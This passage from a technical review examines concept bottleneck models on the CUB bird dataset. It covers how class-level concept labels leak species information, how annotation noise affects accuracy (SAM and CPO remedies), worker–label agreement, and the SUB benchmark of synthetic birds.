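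This model makes the noise look less harmful than it is. If labels flipped independently, the redundant concepts would correct one another. Suppose two species differ on 16 concepts. Someone comparing a bird's labels with both species' rows would confuse the two only if about half of those 16 labels were wrong, which would happen about 0.2% of the time. With four differing concepts, the figure is about 9%. Unless many rows are very close together, classifiers should therefore identify most birds from their per-image labels, but the best one that Saralajew and colleagues trained was right for only 37.5%.

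Limited training data may explain part of the gap, but the errors are not independent, and redundant concepts can't correct errors that have the same cause. Because one worker labelled the whole image, a hidden wing could lead to errors on several wing colours at once, and calling a buff wing brown produced two errors.

Noise also complicates the definition of the artefact. If a researcher took the class-level table and flipped 18% of the labels at random for each image, H(C|Y) would rise from zero to 0.68 bits per concept. Two photographs of a crow would now have different labels, but the differences would be unrelated to the photographs, so I(C;X|Y) would still be zero. Labels are therefore informative about the individual image only if their variation within a species depends on what the image shows.

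### Arbitrary codes instead of attributes

The derivation doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. Suppose a researcher replaces each species' bird attributes with a string of 112 random bits. An encoder can learn to predict the bits by recognising the species, and f can learn to convert each string back into a species.

The chance that any two of the 200 strings are identical is below one in 10²⁹, and two strings differ in 56 places on average, so full intervention would reach near-perfect accuracy. The curve would also rise early, because after m correct bits the expected number of wrong species that still match is 199/2ᵐ, which is 0.8 after eight bits and 0.05 after twelve. Engineers sometimes assign such strings to classes so that a classifier can tolerate several wrong bits, a method called error-correcting output codes. But the bits don't correspond to anything in a photograph, so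 a steep curve would not show that the model had found visual features.

A variant keeps the attributes but shuffles the rows among the species, so that photographs of crows get a gull's list. The distances between rows stay the same. In an independent model, f has the same learning problem as before, with the species names swapped. If every species has the same number of images, accuracy after full intervention is exactly what it was with the true lists. Marking a crow's wings as grey would help the model recognise the crow, even though the label is false.

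In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this one on VLG-CBM, a method in which a language model proposes concepts and an object detector labels the images. The original version assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words. On CUB, the model still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network (76.7%) while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Their explanation is that a concept marked present only in images of one class is nearly the same as the class.

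They then let the detector look for every concept in every image. Accuracy fell substantially with both the real concepts and the random words, and the real concepts did slightly better when each prediction could use only a few concepts. So the labels' dependence on the class had mattered more than the meaning of the words. The parallel with the usual CUB labels is imperfect, because each of the 112 concepts is present in at least ten species, so only a combination of concepts can identify a species.

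Meaningless concepts can also work for a different reason. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examines models that keep a trained image network fixed and add a layer that converts its activations into concept scores. When the researchers filled that layer with random numbers, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, rose with the number of random "concepts" and was similar to that of models with the same number of named concepts.

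Here the class information comes from the image features rather than from the labels. Suppose the activations a lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so that a = Uz, where the columns of U span the subspace. The random layer computes c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix and σ is an invertible function. If there are at least m scores, a label predictor can recover the activations exactly:

a = U(PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c),

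where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. It can then classify the image just as the original network would. This reconstruction needs the exact scores, so rounding them to 0 or 1 would break it. A species code survives rounding.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also show that a trained label predictor can be accurate even when the concept scores are meaningless. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, one model learned its concepts from pictures that looked very different from the test images. It classified every test image correctly with a trained label predictor, but its accuracy fell to 21% with a fixed rule that gives the right label when the concepts are correct. On CUB, a fixed rule would be a weaker check, because an encoder that recognises the species and looks up its row of concept labels produces exactly the vector that the rule maps to that species.

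Neither study overwrote concept scores with reference labels, so the shape of the intervention curve for real models with arbitrary codes is a prediction. The curve's end point in an independent model hardly needs testing, because f only has to distinguish 200 different strings.

### Can a birder answer without knowing the species?

Defenders of class-level labels can point out that Koh and colleagues had in mind a user who can see a wing's colour but doesn't know the species. If that user's answer narrows down the species, the system is working as intended and nothing has leaked.

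There is good evidence for the premise. In *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) present a bird identification tool for non-experts. They argue that most people struggle to name species but easily recognise colours, materials and basic shapes, so a series of easy questions can replace one hard one. The program first analyses the photograph, a step that identified 56.8% of the CUB birds on its own. It then asks the user to click on a body part or choose a colour, selecting the questions that should identify the species fastest. Identifying a bird took about 20 seconds on average, down from 58 in an earlier version, and 27 people tried the tool in a user study.

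The critics' claim that a person must already know the species to supply the label is therefore too strong for a visible, typical attribute. It does hold for arbitrary codes, because nobody could report bit 37 without first identifying the bird.

But unlike the CUB simulation, the same research models how people's answers vary. For each species, Branson and colleagues estimate the probability of each answer people might give, so the program allows for two users answering differently about two crows. The majority vote keeps only the most common answer and treats it as certain.

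Other work on interactive identification also separates the two kinds of user. *Object Recognition with Human in the Loop Intelligent Frameworks* (2019) notes that a user who always answered precisely would identify the birds in an earlier version of CUB within the first few questions, and calls this assumption unrealistic because people's answers are subjective. In *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions*, where users could reply that a part was not visible, accuracy was 45% after fewer than three rounds of questions about attributes, compared with 20% for systems that asked none.

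Let A be the answer a birder gives from the photograph alone. Then I(A;Y|X) = 0, because the answer depends on the species only through what the image shows. The answer can still help the model, which may have missed something the birder saw. If each species has a different row in the class-level label table, then I(C;Y|X) = H(Y|X), so the labels resolve whatever uncertainty about the species the photograph leaves. For example, if a photograph fits two sparrow species equally well, the table supplies the bit that distinguishes them, which no one could get from the photograph.

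When the photograph determines the species, H(Y|X) is zero and this advantage disappears. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for clear pictures of typical birds, such as the hand-checked sparrow images in the 2026 user study. It is weakest when parts are hidden or plumage is unusual, where a careful observer would answer "can't tell" or disagree with the class-level label.

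## The case that annotation noise is the larger problem

A label predictor responds sensibly to a correction such as "wing color: black" only if it learned from concept labels that were mostly right. Some researchers therefore consider errors in the training labels a bigger problem for CBMs than giving every image of a species the same concept labels. They argue that noise damages both the encoder and the label predictor, so even perfect corrections at test time help less than they should. They favor cleaner labels and training methods that tolerate errors.

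Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, provide the main evidence. They start from labels they treat as clean, add a known amount of noise, and compare the resulting models.

### Flipping the training labels

The experiments use CUB with the usual 112 concepts and the 50 classes of Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2). For each image, Park and colleagues flip every concept label independently with probability γ, which ranges from 10% to 40%. The encoder is Inception-v3, an image network with earlier training on a large photo collection, and f is a single linear layer. The main runs follow the independent scheme, so f also trains on flipped labels. The results are averages over three runs:

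| Labels flipped | CUB species accuracy | CUB concept accuracy | CUB species accuracy after full intervention | AwA2 class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

With noisy labels, concept accuracy on CUB falls far less than species accuracy, but the smaller drop is misleading. At 40% noise, the encoder gets 14.6% of the concept values wrong, or about 16 of the 112 for each bird. An encoder that always predicted "absent" would score only about five points lower.

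Park and colleagues do not state outright whether the test labels stayed clean, but the labels must have been clean in these runs, because the encoder scored 85.4% at γ = 0.4. An encoder that agrees with the clean labels for a share a of the values agrees with flipped labels for a share a(1 − γ) + (1 − a)γ, which cannot exceed 60% at that noise level.

The 99.8% in the first row also makes it nearly certain that each species has a distinct row of labels, since the figure could reach only about 99.5% if two species shared one.

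Errors in the class labels did much less harm. When Park and colleagues flipped class labels at the same rates, accuracy hardly fell, and flipping only the concepts did almost as much damage as flipping both. They attribute this to a single linear layer having too little capacity to fit wrong class labels. *Measuring What Matters* reports a similar result on puzzle boards filled with handwritten digits. With 30% of the class labels flipped, an ordinary network lost about twenty points, a CBM with a learned f lost about five, and a CBM whose f was the known rule of the puzzle lost none.

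### Damage to f and damage to the encoder

Accuracy after full intervention measures the damage to f alone. With up to 30% noise in training, f still classifies about nine in ten birds correctly from clean labels. At 40% noise, its accuracy is only 53.1%, well below the 74.3% that the clean model reaches without any corrections. Park and colleagues conclude that corrections at test time can't by themselves undo the effects of training on noisy labels.

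A calculation suggests that f fails so suddenly because, at 40% noise, the vectors it trains on no longer identify their species. A yes/no label that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 1 − H₂(0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits, so 112 such labels carry at most 3.3 bits, but telling 200 species apart takes 7.64 bits. At 30% noise, the maximum is 13.3 bits, which is still enough in principle.

Most of the loss before intervention has another source. At 30% noise, f is right 89.4% of the time with clean labels and 23.3% of the time with the encoder's estimates. The encoder makes more mistakes than before, but its scores also change in scale. If it learns the noisy labels perfectly, it outputs

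qⱼ = γ + (1 − 2γ)cⱼ

for a concept whose clean label is cⱼ. At γ = 0.3, it gives 0.7 to a present concept and 0.3 to an absent one. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, yet the weighted sum for species s becomes

Σⱼ wₛⱼqⱼ = (1 − 2γ) Σⱼ wₛⱼcⱼ + γ Σⱼ wₛⱼ.

The part that depends on the bird shrinks to 40% of its size, and the model adds a constant that favours species with large total weights, whatever the photograph shows. An f trained only on zeros and ones cannot adjust for this.

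The other training schemes provide a check, because there f trains on the encoder's outputs. Park and colleagues report these results for CUB in an appendix:

| Labels flipped | Species accuracy, independent | Species accuracy, sequential | Species accuracy, joint | Concept accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
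| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

The independent and sequential models share the same encoder, but at 30% noise the sequential model is right twice as often as the independent one. About 24 points of the loss therefore come from the mismatch between f and the encoder's scores rather than from information the encoder failed to learn.

Joint training avoids the collapse in species accuracy but does worse on the concepts. At 40% noise, its concept scores match the labels less often than a constant "absent" would, yet the model still recognises half of the birds. The class loss has apparently made the scores encode the species in a way that has little to do with the concepts they are named after. The concept accuracies are ambiguous, however, because they lie close to 1 − γ. They could come from an encoder that memorised the noise and was tested on clean labels, or from a good encoder tested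 on flipped ones.

Several newer designs also avoid the collapse. At 40% noise, a CEM classified 54.5% of the birds correctly, and a stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts, classified 56.4% correctly. The fall to 4.0% therefore reflects one training scheme as much as it reflects noise.

### The concepts that carry most of the loss

The label flips are spread evenly across concepts, but accuracy falls much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average across all 112 concepts, and about 23% qualify. At 20% noise, the encoder's accuracy is 66.5% on susceptible concepts and 99.0% on the others. At 40% noise, the figures are 39.6% and 98.6%.

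f also relies most on susceptible concepts. Park and colleagues took the five concepts with the largest weights for each species in the clean model, and for 189 of the 200 species, all five were susceptible. When they repeated the experiment with different random flips, similar concepts were susceptible, so chance does not explain the pattern. They suggest that these concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise obscures rare concepts.

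The averages suggest a simpler explanation, that the susceptible concepts are mostly the ones present in the species. About a fifth of the entries in a species' row are "present", close to the 23% that are susceptible. If the encoder predicts 98.6% of the absent concepts correctly at 40% noise, then its overall accuracy of 85.4% means it predicts only about a third of the present ones correctly, which is not far from the 39.6% for susceptible concepts. At 20% noise, the same calculation gives 62% for present concepts, compared with 66.5% for susceptible ones.

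Label noise can explain this bias toward "absent". After 40% of the labels flip, a concept present in 20% of the images is labelled "present" in 44% of them. An encoder that learns little about the concept will output something near 0.44, which counts as "absent". This bias would also explain the overlap with the largest weights, since f recognises a species largely by the attributes it has. On this reading, the experiment found a general tendency to miss attributes that are present, more than a specific set of fragile attributes.

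### Sharpness-aware training

Park and colleagues propose one remedy for training and another for test time. The remedy for training is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimisation method that looks for model weights w whose neighbours also have a low loss L:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε).

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced a training method that, at each step, moves a distance ρ from the weights w in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update w. In a test on small photographs, with randomly flipped class labels in the training set and a clean test set, the method did about as well as techniques designed for noisy labels.

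*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) attributes SAM's benefit to the path that training takes, especially early on, rather than to the flatness of the final solution. On the same photographs with 30% noise, the best test accuracy was 17% higher than with ordinary training. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) adds that SAM weakens particular components of the gradient, which slows the memorising of wrong labels. Park and colleagues extend the first paper's analysis to a simplified CBM with two linear layers and show that SAM acts like a penalty on large activations and large final-layer weights.

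The gains on CUB are modest. Species accuracy rises from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%, and susceptible concepts improve by about four points at both noise levels. But the largest gain in species accuracy, from 74.3% to 79.0%, comes with no added noise, so on CUB the method seems to improve training in general rather than specifically correct for noisy labels. The AwA2 results fit the noise explanation better because the gains grow with noise, from 1.3 points on clean labels to 3.4 at 20% noise and 4.7 at 40%.

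### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

The test-time remedy is to correct the concepts with the highest entropy, those whose predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5. In a CUB model trained with 20% noise, correcting ten random concepts raises species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raises it to 82.0%, or to 85.1% if the model also had sharpness-aware training. At 40% noise, species accuracy reaches only 12.4% with both remedies.

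This order also helps clean models. Correcting ten uncertain concepts raises the clean model's accuracy from 74.3% to 87.0%, which is consistent with Shin and colleagues' findings on the order of corrections. All of these corrections come from the species' list, so part of each gain may come from information about the species.

Park and colleagues justify the choice with an approximation. For a linear f, the expected benefit of correcting concept i is roughly

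δᵢ ≈ E[ |wᵢ · ∂ℓ/∂f · (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)| ],

where ℓ is the loss on the class. If all weights wᵢ are about equal in size and the gradient is bounded, the benefit depends mainly on the expected error |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|. For well-calibrated probabilities this error is 2ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ), which, like entropy, peaks at 0.5. The assumption of equal weights sits badly with the finding that susceptible concepts have the largest weights, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold in practice. They do find a positive correlation between uncertainty and susceptibility among the susceptible concepts.

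Correcting just one of the most susceptible concepts could add around ten points of accuracy at 20% and 30% noise, and correcting fewer than five often restored the clean model's accuracy. Park and colleagues note that nobody could do this in practice, because measuring susceptibility requires a model trained on clean labels. They also chose the five most susceptible concepts separately for each class, so which concepts to correct already depends on the bird's species.

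### Deliberately wrong corrections

To simulate user mistakes, Park and colleagues also overwrote randomly chosen concepts with the wrong value. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few such errors, while models trained on noisy labels lost accuracy much faster on both datasets. This supports the claim that noisy training makes intervention riskier as well as less useful.

Part of the fragility comes from the form of f. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares logistic regression, a linear f, with a label predictor that stores a typical concept vector for each class and chooses the closest one. Both lost accuracy as the share of wrong concept values at test time grew, but logistic regression lost more on every dataset. This is probably because an error in one heavily weighted concept can dominate a weighted sum but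 changes the distance to a whole vector only a little. A more flexible f does not by itself solve the problem. When Park and colleagues replaced their linear layer with a two-layer network, accuracy was slightly lower at every noise level.

### Treating labels as preferences

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change the loss function instead in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*. They point out that even correct labels can become wrong during training, because the usual random cropping of photographs may cut off the part a label describes. Their method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), assumes only that a label is better than the model's own guess, not that it is correct.

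For each concept, CPO draws a guess c′ from the encoder's current probabilities π and compares it with the recorded label c. In the basic version, the loss is

−log σ( log π(c|x) − log π(c′|x) ).

If the guess equals the label, the loss is the constant log 2 and the encoder does not change, so a wrong label does no harm in this case. If the guess differs, the loss is −log π(c|x), the ordinary cross-entropy. Since the guess differs with probability 1 − π(c|x), the expected gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by that probability.

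Penaloza and colleagues prove that noise shifts the CPO gradient less than it shifts the cross-entropy gradient. The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because it compares the absolute sizes of the shifts, and CPO gradients are always smaller than cross-entropy gradients. Multiplying the cross-entropy loss by one half would also reduce the shift in its gradient.

CPO changes the encoder's confidence. Suppose a concept is clearly present and its label flips with probability γ. Training with cross-entropy leads to the predicted probability q that satisfies (1 − γ)(1 − q) = γq, while CPO leads to the one that satisfies (1 − γ)(1 − q)² = γq². With 20% noise, q is 0.80 for cross-entropy and 0.67 for CPO. Both encoders still favor the correct label, but the CPO encoder is less confident. This is consistent with the observation that its predictions are more uncertain when something blocks the view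 of the bird. Penaloza and colleagues suspect that the gain in accuracy comes from better gradients early in training.

Their experiments use jointly trained CBMs and CEMs on CUB, AwA2 and a set of celebrity faces. They flip training labels at random with probabilities of 10% to 40%, as Park and colleagues do, but they also try two kinds of structured noise. One alters the labels of whole concept groups, as when a worker calls red wings brown. On CUB, it gave these results for CBMs:

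| Chance of altering a group | Species accuracy, cross-entropy | Species accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

AUC is the probability that the encoder scores an image with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. CPO does better than ordinary training in every row, and its species accuracy falls by only two points. But its concept AUC falls almost as much as it does with ordinary training. CPO therefore protects species prediction far better than it protects the concepts, which suggests considerable leakage.

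The other type of structured noise depends on how certain the CUB worker was. A label rated "definitely" flips with probability 10%, and each lower rating adds ten percentage points, up to 40% for attributes the worker could not see. With this noise, species accuracy was 73.3% for cross-entropy and 79.3% for CPO.

Intervention also worked better after CPO training. When Penaloza and colleagues corrected the most uncertain concepts first, CPO models on CUB kept most of their gains under noise and degraded badly only at the highest rates. However, the appendix says the CPO models and the CEMs were trained with random interventions on 25% of the concepts, and it does not list this setting for ordinary CBMs. Training with corrected values could account for part of the advantage.

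### Whether flips imitate real annotation errors

In these experiments, the "clean" labels on CUB are class-level labels, so every photograph of a species has the same concept vector. Noise is therefore measured against that vector rather than against what each photograph shows. For example, if a crow's wings are out of sight and the label changes from black to not black, the experiment counts the change as noise, although a careful observer might have recorded the same thing.

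Flipping labels image by image makes some labels false and also makes them differ between photographs of the same species. An experiment in the appendix of Park and colleagues' paper helps separate these effects. They asked ChatGPT to supply the 112 concept labels for each species. By their measure, its answers agreed with the reference labels only 21.8% of the time, yet a CBM trained on them classified 68.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for the usual labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy to 57.7%. Labels that were often wrong but constant within a species thus did less harm than mostly correct labels that varied at random, as expected from the argument about arbitrary species codes.

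Random flips are also unusually easy to repair on CUB. Because the flips are independent, a second majority vote within each species would restore nearly all of the labels at noise levels up to 30%. The networks in these experiments lose accuracy partly because their training does not make use of the labels being repeated across images of the same species.

Real errors are less evenly spread. Saralajew and colleagues find that disagreements between workers and the species' list cluster in concepts that are hard to see, such as details of the tail. In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the list marks as absent. Absent entries are four times as common as present ones, so workers left out roughly a third of the attributes on a species' list and added about 15% of those not on it. Uniform flips change present and absent entries at the same rate. Park and colleagues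 also tested noise within concept groups and between neighbouring concepts, and found broadly similar losses, but neither variant depends on what is visible in the image.

How much label noise hurts also depends on the dataset. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) corrupts training labels in ASIA and ALARM, two datasets based on models of medical diagnosis and patient monitoring. Even with 60% of the labels wrong, task accuracy stayed close to its level with clean labels in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, although concept accuracy fell substantially. Noise lowers task accuracy much more on CUB, which has 200 similar classes.

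Training on the workers' own labels avoids artificial noise. Saralajew and colleagues trained joint CBMs on the same 112 concepts, using either class-level labels or the workers' per-image labels. Species accuracy was 72.6% with class-level labels and 58.2% with per-image labels. For CEMs, the figures were 76.9% and 67.5%. Real per-image labels lowered accuracy, as we would expect if annotation noise were the larger problem. But critics of class-level labels predict the same drop, because per-image labels don't give the encoder a fixed code for each species. Separating the two explanations would require accurate labels for individual photographs, which CUB does not have.

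## Whether class-level labels are true of the individual image

Without accurate labels for individual photographs, nobody can directly count how often a species' list of labels is false for a particular bird. The closest substitute is to compare the list with the labels a worker recorded for that photograph. When the two differ, critics of class-level labels mostly blame the list, while defenders of those labels and researchers who consider annotation noise the larger problem mostly blame the worker.

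### How often the two labels agree

Saralajew and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for all 112 concepts. For image i and concept j, let aᵢⱼ be the worker's label and φⱼ(yᵢ) the class-level label for the image's species. Let Kₜ be the set of image–concept pairs that the worker gave a certainty rating of at least t, on the scale from 1 to 4. Agreement is the share of these pairs on which the two labels match:

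Agreement(t) = |{(i, j) ∈ Kₜ : aᵢⱼ = φⱼ(yᵢ)}| / |Kₜ|.

Over all pairs (t = 1), agreement is about 82%. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) found 82.5% using its own majority vote over the images of each species.

The figure sounds better than it is because about 80% of the class-level labels are "absent", so a worker who never ticked an attribute would reach about 80% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.49 here, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

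For an average photograph, the two records differ on about 20 of the 112 concepts.

Agreement is much lower for attributes that the list marks as present. Bader and colleagues examined 17 of the 112 concepts and counted only images of species that have the attribute according to the class-level label. The worker had recorded the attribute in 57.5% of these images, barely more than the 50% it needs to pass the vote. If every bird of these species visibly had the attribute and workers missed it 20% of the time, the figure would be 80%. So either workers miss these attributes far more often than that, or many of the photographs don't show them.

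### Why discarding uncertain labels barely helps

When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels rated "definitely", about 55% of all pairs, agreement with the list rose to just 84%. It should have risen sharply if most mismatches came from guessing. The discarded 45% must have agreed about 80% of the time, so the rating is a weak predictor of whether a label will match.

One reason is that the two records mostly agree even when a part is hidden. Suppose a crow's wings are out of sight and the worker ticks none of the six wing colours. The list marks "black" as present and the other five as absent, so the records agree on five of the six concepts, or 83%. Removing such pairs removes about as much agreement as disagreement.

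Filtering also doesn't remove disagreements caused by real differences between birds. If a list is based mostly on black males, a worker who can clearly see that a female is brown will contradict it and choose the highest certainty rating.

Confident workers can also be wrong. Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to each label all 28 attribute groups for two CUB photographs, assigning a probability to every option they found plausible. People tended to overstate high probabilities and often rounded them up to 100%. One participant gave badly calibrated probabilities for the shape of a wing that was hidden from view. Many "definitely" ratings on the original four-point scale are probably overconfident too.

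When Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species from the workers' labels alone, keeping only the "definitely" labels reduced accuracy substantially, because the filter removed useful information along with the errors.

### Hidden parts, varied plumage and workers' mistakes

Saralajew and colleagues write that class-level labels can disagree with an image when pose, obstacles or low resolution hide an attribute typical of the species. In their example, the labels include a leg colour and a size that an observer can't judge from the photograph.

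The vote also removes variation within a species, such as the difference between male and female red-winged blackbirds. If most of the photographs show males, every bird of the species is labeled "wing color: black". A worker who correctly describes a female's wings as brown then disagrees with the class-level labels on two attributes, black and brown.

The third source is the worker. In another example from Saralajew and colleagues, only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker recorded attributes of the body and tail.

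These sources produce different patterns. A hidden part usually leads to a conflict in which an attribute is present in the class-level label but absent in the worker's record. A bird with unusual plumage, such as the female blackbird, tends to produce one conflict in each direction. But in 64% to 65% of all conflicts, the worker marked an attribute as present when it is absent in the class-level label, and the imbalance grows slightly as certainty rises. Neither hidden parts nor a simple exchange of one colour for another can explain this surplus.

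Saralajew and colleagues attribute the surplus to the 50% threshold, which removes any attribute that only a minority of a species' images show. When workers split between two names for a colour, both names can fall below the threshold, and all of those workers' answers then conflict with the species' list. But workers who tick too many boxes would produce the same surplus. The direction of the conflicts therefore shows that hidden parts are not the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the conflicts usually come from the threshold or from worker error.

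Agreement is lowest for attributes that are hard to see, especially fine details of shape and attributes of the wings and tail. It is higher for overall colour and size, which are visible in almost any photograph. Across attribute groups, agreement falls as the share of hidden parts rises, and Saralajew and colleagues take this as evidence that poor visibility is a main cause of the mismatch.

Visibility doesn't fully explain how hard a concept is to label. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, eye colour seemed easy to label, while answers for size and upperparts colour varied much more. Several colours can be right for the same back, and people can disagree about the size of a bird in full view. The comparison between groups also depends on how many options each group has, since every additional colour that is neither on the list nor selected by the worker counts as an agreement.

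### What a concept accuracy of 95% means

An encoder that reproduced every worker's label exactly would score only about 82% against the class-level labels. The CBM and CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels scored about 95%. They conclude that an encoder can score so far above 82% only by using cues to the species to predict attributes that are typical of that species but not visible in the image.

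Their cross-check on the same models shows how closely the predictions follow the list. Measured against the workers' labels instead, concept accuracy was about 81%. Let s_c be a model's accuracy against class-level labels and s_w its accuracy against the workers' labels. The two scores differ only because of the 18% of pairs on which the labels conflict, so the share u of conflicts in which the prediction matches the class-level label is

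u = ½ · (1 + (s_c − s_w) / 0.18).

For the CEM, s_c = 0.949 and s_w = 0.812, so u is 0.88. When the list and the worker disagreed, the model's prediction matched the list about 88% of the time.

That would be damning if the workers were always right, but some of the conflicts are their mistakes, and an encoder that sees the bird correctly should then match the list. Consider an ideal encoder that reports exactly what a careful observer could see in the photograph. Let q be the share of conflicts in which the worker is wrong, and b the share of all pairs on which the worker and the list agree but are both wrong. The ideal encoder would score

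0.82 + 0.18q − b

against the class-level labels. If b is negligible, the score is 82% when workers are never to blame, 91% when they are to blame for half the conflicts, and 95% when they are to blame for 72% of them. The inference from 95% accuracy to cues about the species therefore depends on q being below about 0.72.

Nobody has measured q on CUB. Collins and colleagues give some reason to think it is substantial. They treated the average of the original CUB labels for a species as the correct answer. They called this average a suitable approximation, much less noisy than the labels they collected, but not definitive ground truth. When they checked individual answers by hand, they found genuine mistakes. But CBMs and CEMs had misclassified about half of their photographs, so the task may have been harder than usual. Using the species average also means that a person who correctly reports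 unusual plumage is counted as wrong.

Bader and colleagues found that volunteers picked the intended attribute 94% of the time on synthetic bird images, while workers on CUB agreed with the class-level labels only 79.4% of the time for the corresponding concepts. This suggests that people can do better, but the synthetic images had passed several checks that the attribute was visible, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to better images and how much to more careful people.

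Saralajew and colleagues also trained models on the workers' labels and tested them against the class-level labels. If most conflicts between the two sets were random mistakes by the workers, training could average them out, and the predictions should then match the class-level labels in most conflicts. The models scored about 84% against the class-level labels and 80% against the workers' labels, so their predictions matched the class-level labels in about 62% of conflicts. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the 84% as a sign that the two sets of labels are broadly consistent.

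But a model that always answered "absent" would do almost as well. It would score about 80% against the class-level labels and 75% against the workers' labels. Where the two disagree, it would match the class-level label 64% of the time, because that label is "absent" in 64% of those cases. The experiment is therefore too weak to distinguish workers' mistakes from real differences between birds.

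A value of q above 0.72 still seems unlikely. It would require that hidden parts and varied plumage, which cause conflicts even when the worker has recorded the photograph correctly, account for little more than a quarter of all conflicts. So an encoder at 95% is probably using some evidence other than the named attributes. That evidence need not identify the species, because a black back already makes black wings more likely. The 82% is best treated as the low end of the range for an encoder that reports only what is visible, and the top of that range is unknown.

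### Birds with one attribute changed

Bader and colleagues avoid the question of who is right with SUB, a benchmark of 38,400 synthetic images covering 33 CUB species. Each image shows a bird with one of its species' usual attributes replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. For that image, an encoder that detects crown colour should output yellow, while one that recognises a blue jay and fills in the species' usual attributes should output blue.

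When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the two noise predictions where the predictions were similar, and they reduced this averaging as the images took shape. A second model then checked the images for the attribute, and the researchers kept only the best 50 of 500 for each combination. Four volunteers reviewed samples and removed attributes and combinations that had not worked.

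Seventeen of the substituted attributes are among the usual 112 concepts. The table shows how often standard CBMs detected the new attribute and how often they still predicted the one it had replaced:

| Model | Training labels | Concept accuracy on CUB | New attribute detected | Removed attribute still predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | class-level | 96.7% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM | class-level | 96.9% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
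| Independent CBM | per-image | 85.3% | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint CBM | per-image | 86.0% | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Separate model for each concept | class-level | 79.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A model can thus have a concept accuracy of nearly 97% and still miss the new attribute in more than half of the images. The independent and joint CBMs trained on class-level labels predicted the removed attribute more often than the new one, whereas a CEM trained on the same labels detected the new attribute in 45.7% of images and predicted the removed one in 12.8%. A lower concept accuracy can also mean little, since the model in the last row reached 79.4% by answering "absent" almost every time.

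Only about a fifth of the concepts are present on CUB, so an encoder that guessed "present" at that rate would detect about 20% of the new attributes. This is a fairer baseline than the coin toss used by Bader and colleagues, who point out that every CBM they tested scored below 50%. The standard models trained on class-level labels do better than 20%, so they respond to the visible attribute to some degree.

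Class-level labels cannot explain all of the errors. Models trained on the workers' labels detected even fewer of the new attributes, which suggests that unfamiliar combinations and synthetic images are difficult in themselves. But these models still predicted the removed attribute in only 26% of images, compared with 48% for the independent CBM, as one would expect if class-level labels teach an encoder to predict a species' usual attributes even when the image doesn't show them. Some images also no longer looked like the intended species. For six of the 33 species, reviewers recognised the bird in at most half of the images they checked.

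### The black tern and the fairness objection

Black terns have black underparts in the breeding season, but young birds and adults in winter are white below. In CUB, most photographs of the species show black underparts and some show white ones. The vote gives all of them the label "black".

Shin and colleagues found that models trained on voted labels tended to predict black underparts for the white birds, and that this false prediction helped the models predict the right species. If the encoder instead predicted the color shown in the photograph, the species prediction could be wrong.

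The label predictor explains why. In an independent model, f has seen only black terns with black underparts. Compare the black tern, s, with a rival, r, whose underparts are white, such as Forster's tern. Changing the two concept values from black to white changes the black tern's lead over its rival by

−(wₛ,black − wᵣ,black) − (wᵣ,white − wₛ,white).

Training will usually give the black tern a larger weight than its rival for black underparts and a smaller one for white underparts. Both brackets are then positive, so the lead shrinks.

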